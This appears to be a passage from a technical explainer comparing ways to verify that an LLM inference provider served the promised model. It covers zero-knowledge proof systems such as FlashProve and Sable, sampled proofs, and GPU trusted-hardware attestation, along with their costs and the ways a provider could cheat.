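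Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give these measurements for one H100 with 24 processor cores:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed, 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving speed, one request | 17 tokens per second |
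| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | 72 times on average, 94 at the heaviest load |

At these speeds, a proof takes about a minute for a single request and nearly four minutes for a batch of 24. Constantin reports only one previous proof of this model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

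Proving every answer would still require 70 to 95 times as many GPUs as the service itself uses. Proving one answer in 1,000 would require only 7 to 10 per cent more GPUs, and customers could wait until they had received their answers to choose which ones the provider must prove. The calculation for spot checks with hashes applies here too, so a provider that cheats often would fail some of these checks.

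One proof covers less than the press reports suggest. Solberg describes the default setting, in which a proof checks a single token, the model's choice at temperature 0 after the given text. Checking a 600-token answer would take 600 proofs, or about an hour and a half on one H100 if each took the usual time. A cheaper model that happened to choose the same token would also pass. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but applies a looser rule than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and an answer that the provider cut short still passes.

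The prompt and answer together can't exceed 1,024 tokens. An average request on OpenRouter has about 6,000, by Cankaya's estimate.

FlashProve's integer model picked a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4 per cent in another. If a provider served the 16-bit model at temperature 0 and each token matched independently at these rates, only 37 to 49 per cent of ten-token answers would match the provable version. The match rate would probably be higher for real answers, because a model's own text contains fewer close choices between tokens than text written by people. The integer arithmetic doesn't cause all the difference, because the researchers started from a 4-bit version of the weights and quantization alone changes some tokens. They didn't test how the integer model performs on tasks.

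A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. It also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

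### Sable

Sable proves a complete answer, including every generated token, the stopping rule, and the random sampling. The sampling seed comes from a hash that includes a random number chosen by the customer, so the provider can't pick a seed it likes. The provider could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a number that gives a convenient seed, but the customer can count the refusals.

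On one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, Solberg proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. A 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds and produced a 346 MiB proof. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and about 90 times as long as running the model in FP8 with ordinary software.

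At public rental prices, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. The same number of output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash costs 0.06 to 0.54 cents at the OpenRouter prices quoted earlier. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the proof would cost far more than the answer.

Solberg compared the integer version with the BF16 original and two common 8-bit versions. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems:

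| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Same top token as BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| INT8 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable's integer version loses only 1.4 points on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K, but it picks a different token from BF16 three times as often as the FP8 version does. A customer who was promised BF16 would therefore get a closer match from a provider that secretly used FP8 than from one that served the integer version and proved it. With the proof, the customer does know exactly which version it got. On two Qwen3 models, the integer version agreed with BF16 at 82.4 and 88.7 per cent of positions and scored at most 1.7 points lower on the same two tests.

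Raising the precision of two of the inputs to attention from 8 bits to 12 would close about 37 per cent of the gap in how well the model predicts text. Solberg estimates that proving would then take 30 per cent longer for 4,096 tokens and 68 per cent longer for 16,384.

Serving the integer version looks practical for this model. Solberg's software took 1.86 seconds to process the 4,096-token request, against roughly 1.1 seconds for FP8 on SGLang. It was much slower on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, generating only 5 tokens per second for a single request. If a provider served an integer version, a verifier with the weights and a GPU could go back to comparing hashes and wouldn't need a proof.

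Sable is suitable only for open models, because each proof reveals part of the encoded weights, and a customer could reconstruct all the weights after about 19,000 proofs. But anyone can download an open model's weights, so customers could check an answer by replaying it instead. Reading 4,096 tokens in FP8 took 0.46 seconds of GPU time in Solberg's tests, about a two-hundredth of the time needed for the proof. The proof is therefore useful mainly to someone who can't get a suitable GPU, or who has to convince others who wouldn't trust the replay.

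An honest provider can still fail to produce a proof if an intermediate number gets too large for the integer model's format, because the model then has no defined output. With open weights, the customer can at least run the integer model and confirm that this happened.

Proofs are quickly getting faster to generate. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that they have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but that the gap has narrowed over the past two years. Sable, on Qwen2.5-32B, took 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than the 2024 system zkLLM, although part of that improvement came from a faster GPU.

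### Proving a random part of the work

*Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only part of the computation. The provider commits to the numbers at every boundary between chunks of the model, then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and a few random ones. Lim and Yong ran this on Llama 2 70B, split into 163 chunks, and proved five of them. The 4.34 MiB proof took 1,259 seconds to generate on a server without a GPU and 46 seconds to check.

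The guarantee is correspondingly weak, because with three random chunks per audit, it would take 160 independent audits to have a 95 per cent chance of checking one particular false chunk. The provider must also not control which chunks are picked. If it derives the choice from its own commitments, it can keep changing them until the audit misses the false chunks. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and if half of the chunks were false, three random picks would miss them all in about one attempt in eight. Lim and Yong therefore require an outside source of randomness, which the provider sees only after it has committed.

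This system also proves an integer model. In early tests, TinyLlama produced nonsense because the software stored the running state between layers with only 12 bits. Storing it with about 24 bits fixed this, and the integer version now picks the same token as the floating-point reference at about 85 per cent of positions. The prototype does not hide the weights.

### Proving that floating-point steps are close enough

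FlashProve-Next keeps the provider's normal floating-point service and proves that its steps were accurate to within rounding error. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights it actually uses, its hidden prompts, its sampling rule and a rounding limit for each type of operation.
2. While the model answers, additional software records the numbers that enter and leave each block of the computation. The provider commits to this record afterwards.
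3. A random draw picks some of the blocks and some of the generated tokens.
4. For each block picked, the proof calculates a reference result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within the rounding limit.

For example, storing a number in BF16 can change it by up to 1/256 of its value, so a stored result near 100 may be off by up to about 0.4 from that step alone. Each reference result starts from the provider's own recorded inputs, so rounding differences from earlier blocks don't accumulate. TAO uses similar error bounds, but it relies on a challenger who can rerun the model, whereas here the customer needs only the proof.

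Song tested the limits on five models on a recent NVIDIA GPU. None of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and expert selection exceeded them, nor did any of 1.96 million rows from other operations. This is strong evidence that the limits suit those models on that chip. But Song's target is at most one failed proof in about a million honest responses, and a proof with the default settings checks 315 samples. If each sample carries the same small risk, the tests rule out only failure rates above roughly one response in 4,000. The claim that failures are rarer than that depends on mathematical bounds, which hold only if the provider's kernels behave as the published limits assume.

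By default, a proof takes 105 samples from each of three groups, which cover the computation for the prompt, the computation for the answer, and the choice of tokens. If at least half of a group is bad, each sample has at most a 50% chance of missing the bad part, so the chance that all 105 miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still have almost no chance of getting such a response accepted.

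The proof guarantees nothing about cheating that affects less than half of the computation or tokens. Song says that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and remain within the rules. The random samples would still often expose smaller amounts of cheating. If a tenth of one group were bad, for instance, only about one attempt in 64,000 would go undetected by all 105 samples. But a provider that can generate new samples by changing its own commitments may be able to make that many attempts.

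Song chose a threshold of one half because common ways of saving money affect most of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block bad, and quantizing all the matrix multiplications made 68 per cent of blocks bad even before Song adjusted the accounting to include dependent steps. The prompt and the answer need to be counted separately because, with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the answer accounts for only about 5 per cent of the work. If they were counted together, a provider could write the whole answer with a cheap model and stay far below the threshold. A threshold of one tenth would need 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proving would take about 6.6 times as long.

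A provider can skip earlier tokens that barely affect the attention result, because the change stays within the proof's rounding limits. In Song's tests with Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to skip could save 34 to 55 per cent of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number from each attention calculation reduced the saving to 19 to 37 per cent. The proof also doesn't reliably catch a provider that does all the work and then changes a few tokens, which is enough to alter an important answer or hide a short message.

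The system is still far from ready for production. Proving a response from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a GPU, even with 153 samples and a weaker guarantee. For a 30-billion-weight model running in ordinary serving software, Song has so far proved only one part of the full statement, with the relevant weights made public.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can also prove to someone elsewhere what is running there, which is called attestation. A service for language models could use it as follows:

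1. The hardware hashes the software as it loads, and the software hashes the weights before using them.
2. The customer sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number and the hashes with a secret key that ultimately depends on one the manufacturer built in.
3. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with those of approved software and weights.
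4. The approved software signs each answer with a key that never leaves the protected area, so the customer knows which machine the answer came from.

Rounding doesn't matter here because the hashes cover stored files, not computed results. Two chips can produce different logits from the same weights, and both will pass. The provider can also keep its fast kernels and batch requests in any way, and nobody has to repeat the computation.

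The protection has to include the GPU, since that is where the model runs. NVIDIA's H100 supports this, but *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that it requires special hardware and firmware, that the software is still maturing, and that most ordinary GPUs lack the feature. Song adds that the scheme doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run large models.

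Trusted hardware requires the customer to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. Secrets stored on the chip must also stay hidden, and protected areas in general are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or memory use. These attacks mainly threaten privacy, but Chen and colleagues point out that they can also undermine the check if they expose a secret used for authentication. For example, someone with a stolen signing key could vouch for software that never ran.

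Physical attacks are a particular concern because the provider keeps the machine in its own building. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review by the consultancy noze, describes GPU attestation as ready to use within the manufacturer's declared limits. For the H100, the manufacturer does not claim protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Attestation therefore works well against a hacker who has taken over a server, or an employee without access to the hardware. It is weaker against a provider with the money and motive to tamper with its own chips, and weaker still against a government that wants to deceive treaty inspectors. Inspectors may also distrust the manufacturer, particularly if it is based in a rival country.

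**Trusting only the CPU.** Chen and colleagues avoid the need for a special GPU by having a protected CPU check an ordinary one. The GPU calculates attention, and the CPU checks the results with random tests like the matrix example above. For prompts of 6,000 tokens, the first token arrived 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than with an earlier method that left more of the calculation to the CPU. But the GPU's results are floating-point numbers, so the tests again have to allow for rounding.

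**Approved software can still be wrong.** If a host attested the version of vLLM that dropped a marker from Kimi K2's prompts, the hashes would match even though the answers were wrong. Someone also has to check that the approved software does what the provider says, because a program could load the right weights, hash them, and then send difficult requests to a cheaper model elsewhere. Anyone can look for such behaviour in open-source software. With a closed system, the customer needs an auditor who has read the code, can say which hash belongs to it, and repeats the review after every update.
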